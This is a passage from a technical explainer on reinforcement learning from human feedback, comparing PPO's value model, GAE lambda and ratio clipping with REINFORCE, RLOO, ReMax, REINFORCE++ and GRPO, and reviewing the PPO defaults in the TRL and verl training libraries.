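
$$\hat{A}_t = -V_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,V_{t+l} + \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,r_{t+l}$$

The first part is the prediction made before the policy chose token $t$. It doesn't depend on which token the policy chose, so an error in it adds noise to individual updates without systematically favoring any token. Zheng and colleagues note that subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the "leave me alone?" example, this part accounts for 4.63 of the 4.91 advantage for "me", so the large error is less harmful than it looks.

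The second part contains the predictions made after the choice. These do depend on the token, so if the value model wrongly predicts that a certain phrase will lead to a good answer, PPO reinforces that phrase. At λ = 1 this part disappears. The third part contains the actual rewards, with less weight on later ones.

The next table shows how λ changes the first token's advantage in the three-token example, where the final score was 2.0. The last column gives the final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage for a 53-token answer, the longest the summarization recipe allows.

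| λ | First token's advantage | Direct weight of the final reward over 53 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.845 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.906 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0.970 | 100% |

Over three tokens, a GAE λ of 0.9 gives nearly the same result as 0.95. Over 53 tokens the difference is large, because the direct weight of a reward halves about every 7 tokens at 0.9 and every 14 at 0.95. The rest of the reward's effect on the first token has to come through the value model's later predictions. That works well if those predictions fall partway through an answer that is going wrong, and badly if the predictions before the EOS token are still meaningless.

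Zheng and colleagues compared different values of λ by plotting the value predictions and advantages. The estimates varied less with λ = 0 than with λ = 1, but training was numerically less stable. The instability probably arises because the estimate for every token except the last then depends entirely on predictions that are still changing. Some programs make this worse by also using the GAE estimate as the value model's target. In the example, the first token's target would be 1.175 at λ = 0, close to the value model's next prediction of 1.2, although the rewards sum to 1.97.

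The researchers used 0.9 in all their other experiments because most earlier PPO programs had used it. The plots show that the extremes have drawbacks, but they give no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.95. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues took their 0.95 from OpenAI's setup and didn't test alternatives. Dubois and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used 1 and got good results on chat, so the extra noise at that setting is evidently manageable, at least with their batches of 512 answers.

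The lower λ in the Fudan recipe may help explain why its researchers saw a benefit from pretraining the value model. They trained on chat, where answers are often much longer than 53 tokens. At λ = 0.9, a token more than about 44 steps from the end gets less than 1% of the final reward directly. Almost all of its credit depends on the value model, so the quality of the first predictions matters more than it would at λ = 1. In a 5,000-token reasoning trace, even a λ of 0.95 would leave all but about the last 90 tokens with less than 1% of the final reward directly, and a systematic error in the value model could then distort the credit for nearly the whole trace.

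## Can the value model and ratio clipping be dropped?

With λ = 1, the value model supplies only a baseline, which PPO subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. Some other ways to get a baseline take less compute. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that training on human preferences needs neither a value model nor ratio clipping. Their group, at the AI company Cohere, removed parts of PPO one at a time until they had a much older and simpler algorithm.

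### Why an SFT model might not need PPO's safeguards

A simulated robot's policy starts with random parameters. Its rewards vary widely from one attempt to the next, and a single large update can ruin it. PPO addresses these problems with a value model, which reduces the noise in the advantages but adds bias through its own errors, and ratio clipping, which limits the size of the updates.

An SFT model is already competent. Ahmadian and colleagues examined one based on Llama and found that after the first token of an answer, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the 16 most likely, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, together had more than 90%. They infer that very noisy updates are unlikely in this setting, so it makes little sense to accept bias to reduce noise further.

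These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because whole answers still differ a great deal and the noise in the updates depends on how much their scores differ. For example, a policy that picked the most likely token 60% of the time at each of 50 steps would pick it at all 50 steps in fewer than one in 100 billion answers.

The experiments are more convincing. The researchers ran PPO on HH-RLHF with Llama-7B and set λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at 1 and fell with each lower value, so in this setup the value model's errors did more harm than the noise it removed would have. A better-trained value model might have narrowed the gap. The test also compared training rewards rather than judgments of the answers.

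### Clipping has little to do

Ahmadian and colleagues next switched off ratio clipping and value clipping together, which made no meaningful difference to the reward curves. They then removed the probability ratio as well, with λ at 1, and the reward either stayed the same or rose slightly. Clipping had been active less than 5% of the time on average for every dataset and model they used.

That figure is partly due to their training settings. They made only two updates on each batch, so clipping could take effect only in the second, and they used a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

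Rare clipping may also explain why Zheng and colleagues saw little effect when they changed the clipping range, since the change would affect few tokens if few reached the limit. They listed clipping among the secondary tricks and relied on the KL penalty for stability.

Almost every recipe includes ratio clipping, usually with a range of 0.2, but the groups that measured it found that it rarely mattered at low learning rates with a few updates per batch. Clipping never took effect in the Allen Institute group's main setup, and it affected at most about 2% of the ratios when Huang, Liu and von Werra compared versions of Adam.

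The finding may not hold for a run that makes ten passes over each batch. Schulman and colleagues made many passes when training simulated robots, and training without any limit failed badly. Clipping takes almost no computation, so a developer who already has it working gains little by removing it. The share of clipped tokens is also worth logging, since a sudden rise suggests that the learning rate is too high or that the policy is training on outdated answers.

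### Treating the whole answer as one action

Removing the value model saves much more. PPO with λ = 1 and no ratio or clipping is an algorithm that Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient, and it still uses a value model to supply a baseline for each token. To do without one, they treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward:

$$R(x,y) = S_\psi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

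This is the usual score minus the KL penalty for the whole answer. They then apply REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which changes the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that most increases the answer's log-probability. In their version, the baseline $b$ is the average of all rewards so far in training. The update makes every token in the answer more likely if the reward is above $b$ and less likely if the reward is below it.

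Most of the reward arrives at the last token, so this simplification only slightly changes the total reward assigned to each token. In the earlier three-token example, the rewards from each token onwards sum to 1.970, 1.995 and 2.005. REINFORCE gives all three tokens 1.970, because each token's total also includes the KL penalties of the tokens before it. The larger change is in the baseline, which is now the same at every position.

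### Comparing answers to the same prompt

An average over the whole of training is a crude baseline, because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples $k$ answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the rest:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R(x,y^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y^{(j)})\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

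Suppose the policy writes four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The third answer has no effect on the update because it is exactly as good as the average of the others. Leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the expected update correct, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that answer. In practice, leaving it out changes only the scale, since subtracting the mean of all four would give −2, −1, 0 and 3, which are the same numbers multiplied by three-quarters.

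With two answers per prompt, RLOO raises the probability of the higher-scoring one and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. This resembles DPO, except that both answers are sampled from the current policy and the reward model's scores set the size of the update.

RLOO also learns from poor answers. Ahmadian and colleagues compared it with RAFT, which samples several answers and trains the policy to imitate only the best one. With four answers per prompt, RLOO's win rates were 0.8 to 4.7 points higher than RAFT's across their three tasks. When they added large random errors to the scores, RAFT lost far more reward than RLOO. A misjudged answer can become RAFT's only training example for a prompt, while RLOO also trains on the other three.

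### How the methods compared

The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR summarization, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on HH-RLHF. On 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the reference summaries for TL;DR and with the answers annotators preferred for HH-RLHF. The table gives win rates and, in the last column, the average length of the Llama models' answers.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama | Tokens per answer, Llama |
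|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

Comparing REINFORCE with vanilla policy gradient tests whether treating the answer as one action worsens results. REINFORCE scored 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher. With 1,000 prompts, differences this small could easily be chance, so they show no detectable loss but don't establish a gain. The result is good evidence that the value model contributed little on these tasks.

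RLOO with four answers beat REINFORCE by 5.8 to 8.8 points. Both methods have the same expected update, and RLOO's main advantage is less noisy updates, so noise still matters with a strong SFT model. The results suggest that a few extra answers can reduce this noise without a value model.

### ReMax and the cost of a value model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already made a similar case against PPO in *ReMax*. They point out that a value model is most useful when episodes take a long time to finish or the environment behaves randomly. In chat, the policy can finish an answer in seconds, and each new token is added to the end of the existing text. The reward model then scores the whole answer.

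ReMax generates two answers to each prompt. It samples one normally and builds the other greedily, by choosing the most likely token at every step. The greedy answer's score is the baseline:

$$\hat{A} = S_\psi(x,y) - S_\psi(x,y_{\text{greedy}})$$

If the greedy answer scores 3.5, a sampled answer that scores 6 gets an advantage of 2.5, and one that scores 1 gets −2.5. ReMax then updates the policy as REINFORCE does, training on the sampled answers but not the greedy one. It can also add a KL penalty to the reward in the usual way.

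Li and colleagues found that in PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, the value model and everything needed to train it used 46% of the GPU memory, compared with 4% for the reward model. The value model uses more because training also requires memory for its gradients and the optimizer's running averages. ReMax saved about 46% of the memory and ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, even though it generates a second answer to each prompt. It could train Llama-2-7B on 80-gigabyte A800 GPUs without moving the optimizer's data out of GPU memory, which PPO could not do. It also removes four settings: the clipping range, λ, the value model's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

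The two groups appear to disagree about noise, but they tested different versions of REINFORCE. Li and colleagues used no baseline, and found that REINFORCE had large, noisy gradients and performed poorly on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. The Cohere group subtracted an average score as a baseline. In one minibatch from Llama-2-7B, the scores ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. Suppose answers to a difficult prompt usually score −14 and the policy writes one that scores −12. Without a baseline, REINFORCE would make this unusually good answer much less likely. Li and colleagues add that a running average doesn't solve the problem, because it is the same for every prompt. RLOO's lead over REINFORCE in the Cohere results supports this.

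A Mistral-7B model trained with ReMax won 94.78% of its comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and scored 7.739 on MT-Bench. ReMax can therefore produce a strong chat model, but these results don't show whether it is better or worse than PPO, because text-davinci-003 is not a PPO-trained copy of the same model. Li and colleagues did compare the two methods, and report that ReMax matched or surpassed PPO, "possibly due to simpler hyper-parameter tuning".

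### Was PPO tuned well enough?

The same doubt applies to the Cohere results, and there are several reasons to think their PPO was weak. On HH-RLHF with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about a sentence, while RLOO's averaged around 60. The KL penalty alone can't explain the difference, since both methods used a β of 0.1.

PPO also lost to DPO on that task by 30 points. Xu and colleagues found PPO clearly ahead of DPO using the same preference data and a Llama 2 model of the same size. The Allen Institute group found the two methods about equal. On summarization, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a Pythia model of the same size with PPO, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time. The Cohere group's PPO model won 67.6% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but it suggests that a well-configured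 PPO could come close to RLOO's 77.9%.

Vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 20.3 points on HH-RLHF with Llama, and the setting of λ may account for much of the gap. Vanilla policy gradient differs from PPO mainly in using λ = 1 and dropping the ratio and its clipping. Removing clipping made little difference to the reward curves, so λ is the most likely cause. Dubois and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both set λ to 1 in PPO, so their versions were closer to vanilla policy gradient than to the PPO in this comparison.

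The learning-rate search covered two values for PPO (10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵) and three for RLOO. This difference probably mattered little, because every method ended up with 10⁻⁶ and the extra value was higher. A more serious gap is that the search included nothing lower than 10⁻⁶. Zheng and colleagues used half that rate for their policy and a higher rate for the value model.

Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study over-optimization, and they had no human judges. They also evaluated each method at the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which is risky if a high reward can mean the policy is exploiting the reward model. Their results are strong evidence that REINFORCE and RLOO can train a good model with a much simpler setup, but much weaker evidence that these methods beat a carefully tuned PPO.

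### REINFORCE++ and normalizing over the batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the value model but keeps ratio clipping. Its basic version samples one answer per prompt. To compute each token's advantage, it takes the answer's score minus the KL penalties from that token onwards, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. PPO would compute the same advantages with λ = 1, whitening and a value model that always predicted 0, so the method is closer to existing PPO programs than its name suggests.

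Hu and colleagues present their method mainly as an improvement on GRPO, which also compares several answers to the same prompt but divides the differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, GRPO's advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. For rewards of 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.04, they are about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so a trivial difference in reward has as much influence as a large one. With four answers the advantage can never exceed about 1.73, so Hu and colleagues exaggerate when they write that it can "explode" when the rewards are similar, but GRPO does give random differences too much weight. Dividing by the standard deviation of a batch of 1,024 or more answers mostly avoids this.

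For chat, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. They evaluated the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus the greedy answer | 45.1 | 805 |
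| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

REINFORCE++ matched GRPO with a quarter as many answers per prompt. It also stayed closer to the reference model, while GRPO's KL divergence rose quickly, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-optimization. They argue that REINFORCE++ is more efficient because its score divided by answer length is higher, but that measure would favor any model that writes less and doesn't compare quality at equal length.

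The result is surprising given the ReMax argument, because REINFORCE++ subtracts the same mean for every prompt. If answers to one prompt score around 5 and answers to another around −5, REINFORCE++ makes nearly all of the first group more likely and nearly all of the second group less likely. More varied prompts may explain the result, since a batch of 1,024 answers covers 1,024 prompts with one answer each but only 256 with four each. The gap of about two points between REINFORCE++ and RLOO is also small for a comparison with only one score per method.

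This chat comparison had no PPO baseline. Hu and colleagues included PPO in a separate test, where a 7-billion-parameter model used Python to solve mathematics problems. A variant of REINFORCE++ that first subtracts the mean reward for each prompt averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The reward in this test depended on whether the answer was correct, so the result is weak evidence about training against a learned model of human preferences.

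### What the extra answers cost

Methods without a value model save memory, but some of them offset part of that saving by generating more answers. For 512 prompts, PPO and REINFORCE generate 512 answers, ReMax generates 1,024, and RLOO with four answers per prompt generates 2,048. RLOO trains on all of its answers, while ReMax uses half of its answers only as baselines.

Sampling more answers per prompt didn't always help. On HH-RLHF with Pythia, RLOO did 3.9 points better with two answers than with four. A developer with a fixed generation budget has to choose between more answers per prompt and more prompts. The Cohere win rates don't show whether RLOO would beat PPO on the same budget, because RLOO sampled more answers to each prompt. PPO and REINFORCE can be compared more fairly because both sample one answer per prompt, and REINFORCE did better on all three tasks.

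### Losing credit for individual tokens

Without a value model, every token in an answer gets the same or nearly the same credit. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt usually score 2, but one answer contains a wrong date halfway through and scores 1. With a baseline of 2, REINFORCE gives every token in that answer an advantage of −1, including those in the correct sentences.

A perfect value model would predict 2 before the date and 1 after it. With λ = 1, PPO would give an advantage of −1 to the date and everything before it, and 0 to everything after it. With λ = 0, only the date would get −1. REINFORCE isn't biased against the correct sentences, because they also appear in better answers, where they get positive advantages. But it needs more samples to identify which tokens lowered the reward, especially when answers are long.

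In the Cohere experiments, λ = 0 gave the lowest reward, so the value model was evidently far from perfect. Those experiments also used short texts, and RLOO's chat answers averaged about 60 tokens. The answers in the REINFORCE++ comparison were more than ten times as long, so training without a value model can work at that length. However, that comparison did not include a PPO run, so these results don't show whether a good value model would have done better.

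## Which of these settings did public training libraries adopt?

Most developers who try PPO start with a training library's default settings, so those defaults can spread further than the recipe they came from. Hugging Face's TRL has had two PPO trainers, one based on OpenAI's early code and the other on the summarization recipe of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues. PPO-max had much less influence on the defaults.

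Other libraries concentrated on scale and speed. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, replicates InstructGPT's training pipeline and can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *OpenRLHF* (2024) schedules the models with a program called Ray and generates answers with vLLM, a fast text-generation program, so it can train models with more than 70 billion parameters. *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind the library verl, reports training 1.53 to 20.57 times as fast as other RLHF systems, but this speedup doesn't show whether the systems produce equally good models.

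TRL and verl publish a default for each PPO setting. The verl column below uses the values in verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language settings guide updated in July 2026. The last column lists recipes that used the same value, though the library may not have taken the value from them.

| Setting | TRL 0.11.0 | TRL 1.9.0 | verl, July 2026 | Recipes with the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in the reward | On | On | Off | Nearly all (TRL) |
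| KL coefficient β | Starts at 0.2 and adapts | 0.05, fixed | 0.001, fixed, if switched on | Summarization recipe (TRL 1.9.0); Anthropic's 2022 assistant (verl) |
| Score normalization and clipping | Optional, off | No setting | No setting listed | Summarization recipe (TRL) |
| Reward whitening | Off | Off | No setting listed | Summarization recipe (TRL) |
| Advantage whitening | On | On | On | Summarization recipe (all three) |
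| Start of the value model | Extra output layer on the policy | Chosen by the user | Same model as the policy | SFT start tested by Zheng and colleagues (verl) |
| Value-clipping range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Summarization recipe (TRL) |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | Summarization recipe (TRL); Xu and colleagues (verl) |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 | Summarization recipe (TRL); InstructGPT (verl) |
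| Penalty for a missing EOS token | No setting | None unless set | No setting listed | Dubois and colleagues also had none |

### The first TRL trainer

Versions 0.1.1 and 0.11.0 of Hugging Face's TRL library use the same main PPO settings, although their documentation credits different OpenAI work. *Trainer*, for version 0.1.1, says the implementation "largely follows" OpenAI's 2019 paper, while *PPO Trainer*, for version 0.11.0, credits OpenAI's 2020 summarization work. In both versions, β starts at 0.2, and a controller adjusts it to keep the KL divergence near 6, the target in the sentiment run by Huang, Liu and von Werra. TRL leaves reward whitening off, whereas OpenAI's 2019 code used it. The KL target suits short texts better than chat, since over a 500-token answer it allows only 0.012 nats per token.

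The worked example for version 0.11.0 trains GPT-2 with a film-review sentiment classifier as the reward model. It uses the EOS token for padding, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* warns against. This probably does little harm, since the classifier takes decoded text as input and doesn't need to locate an EOS token.

Version 0.11.0 has options for rescaling, normalizing and clipping scores, which version 0.1.1 lacked. Users can process scores much as PPO-max does, but all these options are off by default and the documentation gives no source for them. The program also skips a minibatch when its probability ratios are too high, with a default threshold of 10, a safeguard that none of the published recipes lists. It would catch only severe failures, since the ratio of 1.8 that Huang, Liu and von Werra traced to PyTorch's Adam is far below the threshold.

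The learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ was high by the standards of the later recipes, at 28 times the rate Zheng and colleagues used for their policy. An extra output layer on the policy predicts the values, and by default this layer starts with random weights. OpenAI's 2019 program also used an extra layer but set its starting weights to zero.

### How closely does the rewrite follow the summarization recipe?

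Hugging Face replaced this trainer in 2024 with one that first appeared as Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer* and later took over the name PPO Trainer. In the documentation for version 1.9.0, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* states that the implementation is based on the summarization recipe, and most of the settings match. Besides the values in the table, the two share a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ that falls linearly, a sampling temperature of 0.7, a ratio-clipping range of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1 on the value loss. The maximum answer length is also still 53 tokens, which comes from Reddit summaries and would cut off most chat answers.

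The rewrite has no settings for normalizing or clipping scores, so developers who want PPO-max's normalization and clipping have to add them. It takes a separate value model, which can start as a copy of the reward model, as it does in PPO-max and the summarization recipe.

Four defaults differ from the summarization recipe. The first is the batch size, which is 8 answers per GPU, or 64 on a machine with eight GPUs, where the recipe used 512. On a single GPU, the program would whiten advantages by subtracting a mean taken from only 8 answers. By the earlier estimate, that mean would typically be off by about 35% of a standard deviation, compared with 4% for 512 answers.

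Training is also shorter. TRL makes three passes through the prompts by default, whereas Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues made about eight and a half.

The third difference is Adam's constant ε, which is 10⁻⁸ in TRL and 10⁻⁵ in the recipe. For a parameter with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, each update is about 99% of the learning rate with TRL's value and 9% with the recipe's, so the parameter moves about eleven times as far in TRL. Huang, Liu and von Werra found that a difference in how ε works was enough to change the first updates in the 2019 reproduction. No one has tested whether the difference matters here, but a developer trying to reproduce the summarization results exactly should set ε by hand.

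Hugging Face recommends a penalty for unfinished answers but doesn't apply one by default. When a developer sets one, the program subtracts it from the answer's score, while the summarization recipe replaces the score with −1.

The two rules can give quite different results. In the summary ending "leave me alone?", the reward model's output was −1.83 at "alone" and 0.24 at the question mark. Had the answer broken off at either point, these would have been the rewards before the KL penalty:

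| Last token of the unfinished answer | Reward model's output | Summarization recipe | TRL with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone | −1.83 | −1 | −2.83 |
| ? | 0.24 | −1 | −0.76 |

TRL's rule keeps a reward model output that training never made meaningful. Its one practical advantage is that it always lowers the score, wherever the scores are centered.

### Testing the rewritten trainer

Hugging Face tested the new trainer on TL;DR with the 1B SFT and reward models that Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues had released. Only the PPO program was new, so the test is close to running two implementations on the same task. The test command restores several of the recipe's settings, including a total of a million answers and a batch of 64 per GPU, or 512 on eight GPUs. It also adds a penalty of 1 for answers that lack an EOS token, but leaves Adam's ε at its default.

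GPT-4o mini, the judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model. This is good evidence that the program can improve a model, but weaker evidence that it matches the original program, because Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and Hugging Face reports only one run. Two of the original 1B runs failed, so one success at this size is little evidence of how often the trainer fails.

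For debugging, Hugging Face advises developers to watch the reward after the KL penalty, which "should keep going up" if training works as intended, but this reward also went up in both failed 1B runs.

The trainer's other measurements are more useful for spotting such failures. They include the KL divergence from the reference model, the share of clipped updates, the number of EOS tokens and a few sample answers. The trainer also logs an entropy figure, which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, averaged over the batch. Dividing this by the average answer length and taking the exponential gives roughly the perplexity that Zheng and colleagues monitored. For 50-token answers, an entropy figure of 50 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, and a figure of 10 gives about 1.2. Without the division, longer answers can hide the fall in perplexity that accompanies a collapse.

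### verl's defaults assume a reward that can be checked

verl's default training data is GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and its default reward comes from a program instead of a reward model. The KL penalty is also off. According to verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, the program loads a reference model only when some form of KL penalty is on. Default PPO in verl therefore uses two models, the policy and the value model, where RLHF normally uses four.

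This makes sense for mathematics but is a poor starting point for training on preferences. A developer who switched on a reward model and changed nothing else would run PPO without a KL penalty, much like the plain PPO that collapsed in the Fudan experiments.

Switching on verl's KL penalty may do little, because the default β is 0.001, a value that Anthropic thought had little effect. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* refers readers to the InstructGPT paper, where β was 0.02, for more detail on KL control. The sample configuration in *Config Explanation* sets β to 0.005, although the text below it gives the default as 0.001. Copying the sample may therefore produce a penalty five times as large as leaving the setting out.

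Developers can choose an adaptive β in verl instead, with a default target of 0.1, but the documentation refers readers to the source code for what the target measures. If it measures the divergence over a whole answer, it is sixty times as strict as the early TRL trainer's target of 6. If it is an average per token, it allows 51 nats over an answer of 512 tokens, the default maximum length in verl.

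The other defaults are closer to the tuned recipes. verl samples 1,024 answers per batch and makes four updates of 256 answers in a single pass, so ratio clipping can affect only the last three updates. The policy's learning rate is 10⁻⁶, as in the Allen Institute group's runs. The value model's learning rate is ten times the policy's, compared with 3.3 times in the Fudan recipe.

The value model starts from the same chat model as the policy. verl can train it alone for a chosen number of iterations before the policy starts learning, as Zheng and colleagues recommended, but the default is 0. The value-clipping range of 0.5 has no stated source and matches none of the recipes. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the range is half the distance between the two outcomes and will seldom restrict a prediction for long. It would be much more restrictive with reward-model scores that range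 over 10 points.

verl also adds a second limit to ratio clipping. Under the usual rule, a token with a negative advantage can have an unlimited effect on the loss if its probability has risen sharply. When the advantage is negative, dual clipping replaces the usual term with

$$\max\left[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),\; c\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

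where $c$ is 3 by default. With an advantage of −0.906 and a ratio of 4, the usual term is −3.62 and the limited one is −2.72. The limited term stays constant for any ratio above 3, so the token no longer affects the update. This protects against one extreme token, at the cost of not pushing its probability back down. With one pass and a low learning rate, ratios that high should be rare.

As evidence that the program works, verl's documentation reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 56.7 after PPO on GSM8K, compared with 36.4 before. The earlier score comes from the model's developers, so some of the gap may reflect a different test procedure. GSM8K answers can be checked directly, so the result doesn't show how these defaults perform with a learned model of preferences.

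### Choosing a KL estimate

Both libraries let developers choose how to estimate the KL divergence. TRL uses K1 by default and offers K3 as the alternative. TRL adds the estimate to the reward, and *A Comedy of Estimators* found that K3 made training collapse when used this way, so K1 is the safer choice. TRL's documentation could mislead developers here, because it quotes a description of K3 as what "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

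verl's defaults avoid this combination. If a developer switches on the penalty in the reward, verl uses K1. If the developer puts it in the loss instead, verl uses K3. It also offers a correction for K3's inexact gradient, based on a third estimate, K2, which is half the squared difference in log-probabilities. Its gradient for one token is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)^2 = \big(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

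A developer who adds a plus sign to the name of an estimate, as in "k3+", gets K3's value in the logs and K2's gradient in training. K2's gradient at each token position equals the gradient of the true KL divergence there when averaged over tokens that the current policy samples.

### Shared code and separate generation programs

Some of these libraries borrow from one another, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that a method works. verl's developers adapted its GAE function from TRL's PPO trainer, according to comments in the code, and its KL calculation from the same source, according to verl's *Trainer Interface*. TRL's first trainer followed OpenAI's. An error in one of these functions could pass from library to library.

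The code specifies some details that the papers leave open. In version 0.5, verl whitens the advantages after GAE, masking out padding. It sets the value model's target to the unwhitened advantage plus the old prediction. With verl's default λ of 1, this target equals the sum of the remaining rewards, so the two definitions in the literature give the same number.

verl writes answers with a fast generation program such as vLLM and trains the policy with another program, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As with dropout, the policy that wrote the answer then isn't exactly the one in the update. verl has an optional correction, off by default, that weights each token by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability, up to a limit of 2. A token with a probability of 0.20 during generation and 0.25 in training would get a weight of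 1.25. The mismatch is evidently still a concern, since the project's news list announced a generation program in May 2026 that is meant to remove it altogether.

### PPO's place in the libraries in 2026

Hugging Face still distributes its PPO trainer but now classes it as experimental. Its 2026 index of trainers, *TRL*, lists six methods that train on newly sampled answers. Only GRPO and RLOO, neither of which needs a value model, are in the stable part of the library. PPO is the only one of the six without vLLM support, a real disadvantage because it spends so much of its time generating text. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* cites *Back to Basics*, in which Ahmadian and colleagues argue against the value model, and TRL now supports RLOO better than PPO.

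In verl, PPO with a value model is still the default, and the maintainers still update its documentation. Changing one setting replaces GAE with GRPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++. Training on human preferences is still possible, and verl keeps an example that uses HH-RLHF with a reward model, but users have to turn on the reward model and the KL penalty.
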